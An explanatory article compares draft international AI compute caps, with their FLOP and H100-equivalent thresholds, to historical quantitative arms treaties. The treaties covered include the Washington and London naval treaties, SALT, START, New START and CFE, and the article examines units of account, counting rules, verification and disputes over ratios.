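# Quantitative Arms Limitation Treaties as Models for Compute Caps

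## What a compute cap is and which treaties set numerical ceilings

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or on the computing capacity that a party may hold or run without monitoring. No group of states has adopted one. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several since 2023, usually as part of a treaty to halt development of systems they consider catastrophically dangerous. The closest historical precedents are the arms control treaties that governments signed between 1922 and 2010, which set numerical limits on warships, missiles, warheads and tanks.

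### Computation, training and chips

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. A training run is a computation that adjusts those values until the system performs well. It repeats simple arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts an enormous number of times, and each step is one floating-point operation (FLOP). The total number of FLOP is the size of the training run, much as tonnage is the size of a ship. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware. A run of 10^24 FLOP may take a few days on a large cluster of chips and years on a small one.

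Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Developers track its progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly it still predicts. Post-training is the training that follows, including fine-tuning on smaller sets of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. Inference means running the finished model.

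Nearly all of this work happens on AI chips, processors that carry out many such operations in parallel. One design may be several times as fast as another, so a count of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Drafters instead use a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

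Supporters consider a cap feasible because large clusters are conspicuous and the chip supply chain is narrow. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of power, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. However, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has the beginnings of its own supply chain.

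Training compute for the leading AI systems has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### The draft agreement of 2025

The fullest draft of a cap is the one that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers regard artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Under their draft the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. Its numerical core is four limits:

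- No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold".
- No post-training run may exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP, the "Monitored Threshold", must report it beforehand and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- No one may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared and monitored facility.

The authors would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy. They set the ban's threshold slightly below the frontier of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the threshold.

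The draft sets a separate limit on post-training because of those existing models. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and no government can recall the copies. Governments can still prevent large modifications, which take a lot of hardware, so the draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, with the lower limit of 10^23.

The cluster limit of sixteen H100s determines how quickly an unmonitored cluster could reach the FLOP thresholds. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would switch to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed, but would get only half of the chips' theoretical output, so the rate stays the same. At that rate, the cluster's owner could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years of continuous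 running to reach the banned size of 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists.

That limit would be hard to enforce, as the authors expect. They think inspectors and intelligence agencies would easily find a site with 100,000 chips and would probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise find that satellite images reveal facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though that figure rests on a single open analysis. They also find that 100 fit inside a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment. The draft's hardware limit is about 600 times below the size that satellites reliably reveal. Below that size, enforcement would depend on sales records, inspections and informants.

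Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and would let the coalition's technical body change them, though the United States or China could veto a change. They would also restrict AI research, because better methods and data keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of capability.

### Earlier drafts and other numbers

The treaty proposals go back to 2023. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, offered one of the first complete texts, on which Akash Wasil also worked. It proposes a ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 FLOP, and a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review these thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. Miotti credits an earlier proposal by Jason Hausenloy and colleagues for an international body to oversee a moratorium above a set amount of computation. *Taking control*,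 a policy paper from October 2023, proposes national caps, starting with the United States and the United Kingdom, followed by a global treaty.

The 2023 and 2025 drafts both set a limit of 10^24 FLOP but apply it differently. Miotti would prohibit the possession and use of any system above the limit, which would take existing models out of service, whereas Scher and colleagues prohibit only new training. They also define FLOP differently. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues use the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw count in the developer's chosen format.

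Other drafters have chosen much higher numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which specify a threshold. The bans begin at 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, at 10^25 in one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and at 10^27 in two 2025 plans, one by Anthony Aguirre and one by Miotti with other co-authors. If training compute doubles every six months, frontier training runs would take about five years to grow from the lowest of these thresholds to the highest.

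A cap also differs from the compute thresholds that governments have used in regulation, which trigger duties such as reporting but do not themselves forbid anything. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. That speed corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s, compared with 16 in the draft agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the existing rules in three jurisdictions all rely on companies' self-reported figures, and no regulator has an independent technical means of checking them.

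### Treaties with numerical ceilings

Scher and colleagues cite three treaties as precedent for numerical limits. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991, states accepted limits below what they already possessed. The naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). According to Scher and colleagues, START required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads.

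They caution that all such precedents show a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective", and their reasons for expecting their own agreement to work are mostly specific to AI. The scrapping of battleships is good evidence that governments will destroy expensive weapons to meet a numerical limit. Judging whether naval rivalry eased as a result requires looking at the treaty's later history.

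A ceiling is the maximum amount of a limited item that a treaty allows a party to have. The unit of account is what the ceiling counts. The naval treaties mainly used the ton of standard displacement, which is the weight of a fully equipped ship without fuel and reserve feed water. The first nuclear treaties used launchers, meaning the silos, submarine tubes and vehicles that fire missiles. Each side could count many of the other's launchers by national technical means, which are its own satellites, radars and other sensors.

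Warheads were harder to count, particularly once missiles carried multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), several warheads that can each hit a different target. Negotiators dealt with this through counting rules, which assign a number to an object whose actual contents are hard to observe. Under New START, for example, each heavy bomber counts as one warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) calls the five kinds of weapon it covers treaty-limited equipment.

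| Treaty | Parties | What it counted | Main ceiling | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Tons of capital ship and aircraft carrier | Capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | 1923–1936 | Expired after Japan gave notice in 1934 |
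| London, 1930 | The same five; only the United States, British Empire and Japan took on the tonnage ceilings | Tons of cruiser, destroyer and submarine | Cruisers: 323,500 tons for the United States, 339,000 for the British Empire, 208,850 for Japan | 1930–1936 | Ceilings expired |
| London, 1936 | United States, Britain and Commonwealth states, France; others later | Size and guns of each ship, with no total | 35,000 tons for a capital ship | 1937–1939 | Lapsed when war broke out |
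| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines | Freeze on land-based launchers; up to 710 American and 950 Soviet submarine launchers | 1972–1977 | Term ran out; both sides continued to observe it |
| SALT II, 1979 | United States, Soviet Union | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 for each side, falling to 2,250 | Never | The United States gave up informal observance in 1986 |
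| START I, 1991 | United States, Soviet Union; later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Missiles, bombers, and warheads under counting rules | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads for each side | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| New START, 2010 | United States, Russia | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers; launchers | 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all | 2011–2026 | Expired without a successor |
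| CFE, 1990 | Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact | Tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters | For each alliance: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 aircraft, 2,000 helicopters | 1992–2023 in practice | Russia withdrew and NATO members suspended it |

New START initially ran for ten years, and in 2021 the United States and Russia used its only option to extend it by five, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but pledged to stay within the treaty's limits, according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. No treaty has limited the two countries' strategic nuclear forces since February 2026.

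Most of the ceilings in the table limit the total that a state or an alliance may hold. The draft agreement's 10^24 FLOP ceiling instead limits the size of each run. It is the same for everyone, and the number of runs is not limited. It most resembles the 150-kiloton limit on each nuclear test and the 1936 limit of 35,000 tons on each capital ship. The draft comes closest to limiting an overall total in a clause that lets the coalition's governing council, initially the United States and China, limit the number of AI chips produced each year.

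### Quantity and quality

Any of these ceilings limits the number or size of a state's weapons but does not stop the state from improving each one. *Arms Races*, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), still supplies the standard vocabulary for this distinction. Huntington writes that a state increases its military power quantitatively when it expands its existing forces, and qualitatively when it replaces them with new and more effective ones. Qualitative competition is rivalry over how good each weapon is.

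Quantitative and qualitative arms races interact, because a new design can reduce the value of an old lead. Huntington's best example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship with a uniform battery of heavy guns that Britain began building in 1905. By 1908 Britain had 63 battleships of the older type to Germany's 26. Of the new type, the one that now mattered, Britain had authorised 12 and Germany 9. Huntington compared a quantitative race to a marathon and a qualitative race to a series of sprints, each from a fresh starting line.

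Huntington also argued that arms agreements seldom disarm anyone, but instead remove certain areas from the competition and direct it elsewhere. In his view, successful agreements, meaning those that last at least five years, generally restrict numbers because governments can control numbers far more easily than the course of science. Effort then tends to shift to quality. This is one form of substitution, the movement of effort from a capped category into one that is uncapped or capped more loosely. Other forms include a navy turning from battleships to cruisers.

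Huntington welcomed the shift towards quality. He argued that a race in numbers makes war more likely because it takes an ever larger share of national resources, stirs up public hostility and tends to leave one side clearly ahead. A race in technology costs less and tends to bring the rivals level, because laboratories working on the same problem usually solve it at about the same time. His evidence was 13 arms races since 1840, and he admitted that their selection and dates might seem arbitrary, so the claim about war is only a plausible generalisation. The observation that limits on numbers push competition into quality does not depend on that claim.

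That observation is bad news for a compute cap. Huntington wanted to keep two states from fighting, and could accept any amount of invention that left them evenly matched. The drafters of a cap want to limit what AI systems can do, whoever builds them. If developers respond to a FLOP limit by finding better algorithms, the cap can fail even while every party obeys it and no country gains on another.

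## Choosing what to count

Governments can rarely count the thing they want to limit. The naval powers of the 1920s were worried about fighting strength, but they limited ship tonnage. Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union feared each other's warheads, but their first agreement counted launchers. In each case, the unit was a compromise between what mattered and what the other side could observe. A compute cap requires the same kind of choice among operations, chips and electrical power.

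### Tons of warship

American officials began looking for a unit months before the Washington conference of November 1921. The Assistant Secretary of the Navy asked the General Board, a panel of senior officers, to define a "naval unit" (Braisted, 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones, and Naval Arms Limitation*). Two weeks later, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes asked the Board for a "yardstick". The Board treated capital ships as the ultimate measure of naval power. Hughes told the delegates in his opening address that, on his experts' advice, capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of relative strength, and that smaller ships would follow in reasonable proportion (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). A few days later he cabled the American ambassador in Japan that he knew of no objection to the measure (U.S. State Department,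 *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*).

Tonnage had practical advantages. It is divisible, so Hughes could credit each navy with its unfinished ships according to how far construction had gone. It can also be calculated from physical measurements. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so anyone who knows the length, width, depth and shape of the hull below the waterline can calculate the ship's weight. The treaty required each party to report the displacement and main dimensions of every new capital ship and aircraft carrier, once when work began and again at completion, but it gave nobody a right of inspection. Outsiders could check only roughly whether a declared weight fitted the declared dimensions, because one extra foot of depth in the water on a hull 700 feet long and 100 feet wide means well over a thousand tons.

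*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (H.M. Stationery Office, 1924) defines standard displacement as that of a ship that is complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with the ammunition, provisions, drinking water and all other stores it would carry in war, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). The treaty ton is 2,240 pounds. According to the hobbyist history site Naval Gazing (2018), fuel was excluded because the Americans objected to counting it. American ships had to cross the Pacific, so counting fuel would have left them weaker, ton for ton, than ships built for the Mediterranean.

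Standard displacement therefore took no account of range. It also ignored speed, armour, gunnery and age, although the treaty separately limited the calibre of guns. Even the weights were not fully comparable, because ships already in service kept the tonnage their own governments had given them. Britain had used "legend" tons, an older national measure. According to Braisted, the British revealed at Geneva in 1927 that their capital ships came to about 604,000 standard tons. The treaty had listed them at 580,450 tons, due to fall to 558,950 after two new ships replaced four old ones. By the corrected figure, the ratio of the British, American and Japanese battle fleets was closer to 6:5:3 than to the 5:5:3 the Americans thought they had negotiated.

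The wording also left room for argument about what a ship was assumed to carry. In January 1931 a British member of parliament, Commander Bellairs, asked the Admiralty whether all the signatories counted a full wartime load of stores, and how many days of food and water the calculation assumed. According to Hansard (1931), the Admiralty replied that it had no reason to suppose any of them left stores out. The London treaty of 1930 (text held by the National Library of New Zealand) had kept the Washington definition, applying it to all surface warships, and added a separate one for submarines that excluded ballast water, drinking water and lubricating oil as well as fuel.

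### The yardstick of 1929

Tonnage became harder to defend as a measure of strength when the naval powers tried to limit cruisers. The US Navy wanted ships of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Britain, with long trade routes to patrol, wanted a larger number of smaller ships with 6-inch guns. A 1927 conference at Geneva broke down over this disagreement. Both governments accepted parity in principle but had no agreed way to tell when a fleet of large cruisers equalled a fleet of small ones.

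In February 1929 Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's authority on arms limitation, suggested a formula that would express the value of a light cruiser as a fraction of that of a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. Hugh Gibson, an American diplomat, presented the idea to a League of Nations commission in April. By late July the Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, had settled on displacement, age and guns as the three elements. In a telegram published by the U.S. State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*, he wrote that protection and speed were relative to the other factors and did not need separate treatment.

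The General Board disliked the project. According to a thesis published by the Navy Department Library, its members thought it "highly improbable" that anyone could compute a warship's combat value accurately. If there had to be a formula, they wanted only displacement and age in it. On 1 August they proposed:

E = D × A, where A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7) / K

E is combat value, D is displacement in tons and A is the age factor. The Board supplied tables of A and K. If n is the ship's age in years, the formula gives a ship its full value at two years old and then reduces it at a growing rate. Jones's simpler rule subtracted 2 per cent of the original value each year.

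Braisted reports that the Board valued a cruiser at half its original worth at the end of a twenty-year life, while Jones valued it at 60 per cent. Setting K at 972 reproduces the Board's figure. A 10,000-ton cruiser would then count as about 8,600 tons at ten years old under the Board's rule and 8,000 under Jones's. At twenty years, it would count as 5,000 tons under the Board's rule and 6,000 under Jones's. The choice mattered politically because most of Britain's cruisers were already afloat and most of America's were still on order, so a steep discount for age would have reduced the British fleet's counted tonnage.

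Guns were harder to agree on. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because sailors could load the smaller gun by hand and fire it faster, and it was as effective at normal battle ranges. If that factor multiplies displacement, a new 7,000-ton light cruiser is worth 6,720 tons, and one large cruiser equals about one and a half small ones. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, thought one large cruiser equaled between two and a half and four and a half small ones, according to *Peace and Disarmament*, a history of the interwar talks. The two governments discussed a common measure throughout the summer but did not have one, because the Americans kept their own values from the British.

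President Hoover tried to force a decision on 11 September. He called the Board to the White House and had its secretary apply the yardstick to the latest British offer of fifty cruisers. Using only displacement and age, the calculation gave the United States 21 heavy cruisers, ten existing light cruisers and five new light ones. Adding gun calibre reduced the five new ships to four and a half. Hoover asked whether these figures were the correct result, was satisfied with the answer, and assumed the Navy had accepted them as parity. Back in their offices, the admirals said they had confirmed only the arithmetic. According to the thesis from the Navy Department Library, officials visited during the afternoon, and at about eight in the evening the Board accepted a version with five new light cruisers.

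In a September telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Stimson told Charles Dawes, his ambassador in London, that the only point still open was whether three American cruisers would carry 8-inch or 6-inch guns. Further technical argument could add little, and Stimson and Hoover had already begun to back away from the yardstick formula. *Peace and Disarmament* attributes this partly to a fear that the formula would draw public attention to technical detail. Dawes had publicly predicted that a joint commission of naval experts would fail to agree on a yardstick, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"*. At the London conference in 1930, Stimson spoke of the yardstick's "futility", and Jones replied that he had meant it only for particular building programmes at a particular time.

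The 1930 treaty went back to quantities that anyone could state without a theory of naval combat. The text at the National Library of New Zealand defines a cruiser by its standard displacement and the calibre of its guns, and sets separate tonnage limits for ships with guns above and below 6.1 inches. Braisted still gives the yardstick some credit because it brought the British and Americans back to negotiations. It was useful for a single bargain between two governments that wanted one, but as a permanent unit it would have required every party to accept the same weights, which the General Board had pointed out were subjective.

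A similar index exists for AI. Researchers use "effective compute" to mean the FLOP in a training run multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, relative to the methods of some reference year. If a new method needs a third of the computation to reach the same performance, a run of 10^24 FLOP using that method counts as 3 × 10^24. A ceiling on effective compute would appeal to a drafter because, unlike a fixed FLOP ceiling, it would allow fewer raw FLOP whenever methods improved.

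Like the General Board's formula, this one multiplies a physical quantity by a correction for quality, but its correction is harder to agree on. Anyone could look up a cruiser's age, whereas algorithmic efficiency depends on which tasks the tester chooses, since a method may save much computation on mathematics and little on translation. It also depends on training details that companies guard closely, so a government could not apply the index to a rival's model without learning the rival's methods. Pretraining loss, another proposed unit, measures the result of training more directly but has some of the same problems.

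### Why SALT counted launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969 between governments that would not admit each other's inspectors, so they could limit only what was visible to national technical means, such as satellites. Missile silos suited this well because they are large, stay in one place, and take long enough to build that a satellite will pass over many times. Submarines take years to build in a handful of known shipyards, and the hatches on deck show how many missile tubes each one has. Satellites could not count the warheads, which sit under the missile's nose cone inside the silo or tube.

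The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers. Each side also agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other sensors the other used to check compliance, or to defeat them by deliberate concealment. The agreement did not provide for inspections. From the launcher count, each government knew the most missiles the other could fire without reloading. But the agreement did not limit spare missiles in storage or the number of warheads per missile, which grew quickly after 1972.

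### Counting rules from SALT II to New START

SALT II, signed in 1979, had to deal with MIRVs but could still be verified only by satellites, radars and listening posts. Its negotiators settled on flight tests, which these could observe, because a missile has to fly before anyone will rely on it and test flights are hard to hide. An American radar on Shemya, in the Aleutian Islands, could track the separate re-entry vehicles of Soviet missiles as they came down over Kamchatka.

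The rule they wrote runs in steps:

1. If either side has ever flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counts as MIRVed, even if it carries one warhead.
2. If a type of launcher has launched a MIRVed missile or been developed for one, every launcher of that type counts as a MIRVed launcher.
3. Every such launcher counts towards the treaty's lower ceilings, which allowed 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles, and 1,320 when the parties added bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

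The text names the missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, where silos for single-warhead missiles stood among very similar silos for MIRVed ones. The rule deliberately overcounted by treating all of them as MIRVed. An owner who kept single warheads on a MIRV-tested missile got no credit for restraint, but the other side did not have to take the owner's word for what the missile carried.

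Aircraft needed a different solution, because one airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol plane. SALT II required "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that show whether an aircraft can do a bomber's job, so a different coat of paint would not qualify. The Soviet Union promised to alter 31 tankers built on a bomber design within six months of the treaty's entry into force, so that satellite images would show they could not drop bombs. The United States fitted its B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles with distinctive rounded fairings where the wing meets the body.

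START I, signed in 1991, counted warheads by attributing a fixed number to each missile type: three for the American Minuteman III, eight for the Trident II, and ten for the Soviet SS-18. Every deployed missile counted as that many warheads, whatever it actually carried. Inspectors could now visit, and up to ten times a year they could look at a missile's front end to check that it held no more than the listed number.

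The treaty counted fewer warheads on bombers than they could carry because negotiators regarded bombers as less dangerous than missiles. Bombers take hours to arrive, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. Each of the first 150 American bombers with such missiles counted as ten warheads, though the treaty allowed it to carry twenty. Each of the first 180 Soviet bombers with them counted as eight, though it was allowed sixteen.

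For missiles, New START replaced attribution with actual counts. Each side declared how many re-entry vehicles were on each deployed missile. On up to ten visits a year, inspectors chose a missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, which the hosts kept covered to conceal their design. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an inspection would have found none. The negotiators therefore kept a convention for bombers, cruder than the previous one, that counted each bomber as one warhead.

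Suppose a country has 100 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each, 200 Trident II missiles with four each, and 40 bombers that can each carry twenty nuclear cruise missiles.

| Part of the force | Could actually deliver | START I count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Minuteman III | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 200 Trident II | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 40 bombers | 800 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 1,700 | 2,300 | 940 |

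The same weapons count as 2,300 warheads under START I and 940 under New START, a fall of 59 per cent even though no warhead is removed. START I overcounted the warheads on missiles and undercounted the weapons on bombers. New START counts missile warheads exactly but leaves out 760 of the weapons that the bombers could carry. Comparing the two treaties' headline ceilings therefore gives a poor estimate of how far the actual arsenals fell.

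### What inspection gives away

States often refuse the inspections needed to replace attributed counts with inspected ones, even though inspected counts look better. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this refusal in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arms are expensive, so two rivals would usually both gain by agreeing to hold fewer, but each needs to see enough of the other's forces to detect cheating. The same information can show where the weapons are, how ready they are and how to destroy them, and so make an attack more tempting. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reassures one side without endangering the other, and for many weapons no such level exists.

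Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. By their estimate, these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Three cases cannot rule out other explanations for the rarity of arms control, such as governments hoping to win the race. But the argument fits the history of what treaties have counted well. Satellites had already located the silos, so agreeing to count them revealed almost nothing new. The covers used under New START let inspectors learn a number and very little else. A mobile missile is harder to limit because its safety depends on nobody knowing where it is.

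For AI, the danger is theft as well as attack, because anyone who copies a model's full set of weights has the model without having to train it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes confidentiality a condition of any workable scheme. It describes devices that would examine a data centre's activity and report only whether it matches the owner's declaration, so that the other side never handles the weights, data or code. Many of these devices do not yet exist. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get around the hardware methods until research has advanced a good deal, and that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready sooner. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among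 its drawbacks.

### FLOP, chips and power

FLOP per training run is the unit closest to the drafters' concern, because a larger run generally produces a more capable model when methods and data are held constant. A developer can calculate the figure from the size of the model and the amount of training data, but it is nearly impossible to determine from outside, since inspecting a building or a finished chip does not reveal it. Drafters would also need to define a run carefully, because a ceiling on the final training run would not count the compute used to generate training data with another model or to let a finished model work longer before it answers.

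Baker and colleagues divide the task of verifying such a ceiling into parts. Inspectors would test whether a declared run produced the declared model, for instance by repeating selected portions of the training on a trusted computer. They would also have to establish that the data centre ran nothing else. One method is compute accounting, in which meters record the power the chips draw, analysts estimate the amount of computation from it, and the declared work has to add up to that total.

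Small errors in that sum matter a great deal. If an estimate of the average output of 10,000 H100s is wrong by ten percentage points of the theoretical maximum, the total over 100 days is off by about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to hide eight runs at the draft agreement's limit of 10^24. Even a perfect measurement would show only whether the party had obeyed the rule. Baker and colleagues caution that proving a model took fewer than a given number of operations does not show whether the model is safe.

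Chips, like launchers, are physical objects that an inspector can count. A cap on chips limits how much computation a party could perform, but a count does not show what the chips are doing, since the same hardware trains new models and runs old ones. Satellites could count silos one by one, but they reveal chips only when there are enough to fill a large building. The H100-equivalent is also an incomplete measure because it ranks chips by arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how well they can train a large model.

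A drafter could combine the two units with an attribution rule like START I's, counting against each facility all the computation its chips could have done. Applying the rule would require no access to code or weights, but it would not distinguish training from other uses. A thousand H100s running for a year at half their theoretical speed perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a site that only answered customers' questions would appear to have used up sixteen of the largest permitted training runs. Overcounting was tolerable under SALT II because surplus silos, unlike surplus data centres, had no civilian value.

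Electrical power is the easiest of these quantities to observe from a distance. Grid connections, substations and cooling equipment are hard to conceal at a large site, and the utility keeps supply records. But power measures, at best, the rate of computation. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, a 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which at half their theoretical speed would perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. An observer who sees the site drawing full power for a year cannot tell whether it completed a hundred forbidden runs or none. A ceiling in megawatts would also allow more computation over time, because newer chips perform more operations for the same electricity.

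In their draft, Scher and colleagues set limits in FLOP and chips. They include power consumption only as one of the clues intelligence agencies would use to look for undeclared chips.

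## Dividing the total: equal ceilings or existing inequalities

After negotiators choose a unit, they must decide how much each party may hold. In 1922, the naval powers adopted a fixed ratio based on their existing fleets. The United States and the Soviet Union froze unequal missile forces in 1972, then agreed on equal numbers two years later. The CFE Treaty of 1990 set equal totals for two alliances whose armies had been very unequal.

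### The 5:5:3 ratio

The Washington treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. For the three largest navies, the ratio was 5:5:3. Japanese strategists had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of either rival's strength to win a battle in the western Pacific, and the treaty allowed them 60 per cent. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

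Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a limit on bases. In Article XIX, as printed in the State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States: 1922*, the three powers agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases in listed Pacific territories and to add nothing to their repair yards or coast defences there. The clause covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii, for the United States; Hong Kong for Britain; and Formosa and several island chains for Japan. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would have no well-equipped forward base, so it would arrive weaker than its tonnage suggested. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, American code-breakers had read enough of Japan's cables to confirm what Japan would want in exchange for accepting 60 per cent.

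Japan did well for the size of its economy. Its output was only 18 per cent of America's, according to Naval Gazing, so it would have fallen much further behind in an unrestricted building race. Tomosaburō Katō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, understood this. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he saw a treaty would also shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan.

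### The battleship *Mutsu*

A fixed ratio makes exceptions hard to grant, as the dispute over one Japanese ship showed. Under the first American plan, each of the three large navies would have kept one capital ship designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, and Japan's was to be *Nagato*. The Japanese delegates objected that its sister ship *Mutsu* had entered service a few weeks earlier, and that schoolchildren had donated much of the money for it, according to Naval Gazing. Scrapping it would have hurt public morale.

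Japan kept *Mutsu* and scrapped more of its older ships. To restore the balance, the United States completed two more modern battleships and gave up two old ones of 20,000 tons each. Britain had no battleships under construction, so it was allowed to build two new ones of up to 35,000 tons each, but had to scrap four old ones when the new ships were finished. Keeping one Japanese ship therefore added four modern ships to the other two navies. The American allowance rose from about 500,000 tons to 525,000, and the Japanese from 300,000 to 315,000.

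### Resentment in the Japanese navy

Ratification was easy. The US Senate consented on 29 March 1922, less than two months after the signing, and all five powers had ratified by August 1923. Opposition came from inside the Japanese navy. When Japan accepted 60 per cent, Vice Admiral Kanji Katō, who was not related to the minister, Tomosaburō Katō, swore that "war with America starts today!" Tomosaburō Katō became prime minister and built a group of officers who supported the treaty, but he died in 1923. Kanji Katō then organised a rival faction around the demand for 70 per cent.

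In 1930 the London negotiators came close to meeting that demand. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan received 69.75 per cent of American strength in smaller warships overall, though little more than 60 per cent in the heavy cruisers that admirals valued most. The treaty got through only because the emperor intervened. Six weeks after Prime Minister Hamaguchi won final approval for it, a gunman shot him, and he later died of the wound. Over the next few years Katō's faction drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. By 1935 Japan was asking for a "common upper limit", meaning full equality, and it left the system when Britain and the United States refused.

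The ratio was only one cause of that departure. Japan had also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and the Depression had made governments more willing to spend on warships. But the ratio gave the treaty's opponents a grievance anyone could understand. Naval planners placed a high value on the limit on bases that Japan received as compensation, but the public probably valued it much less.

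### The freeze of 1972

In the SALT I Interim Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to start building additional fixed launchers for land-based missiles after 1 July 1972. The agreement set no ratio between the two sides and stated no number for these launchers. The official account reprinted in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) puts the resulting totals at 1,054 launchers for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those still under construction.

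Each side could also add submarine launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, if it retired the same number of older launchers. These exchanges left the totals unchanged at 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet launchers. The agreement counted only launchers, and the Soviet Union had 38 per cent more of them.

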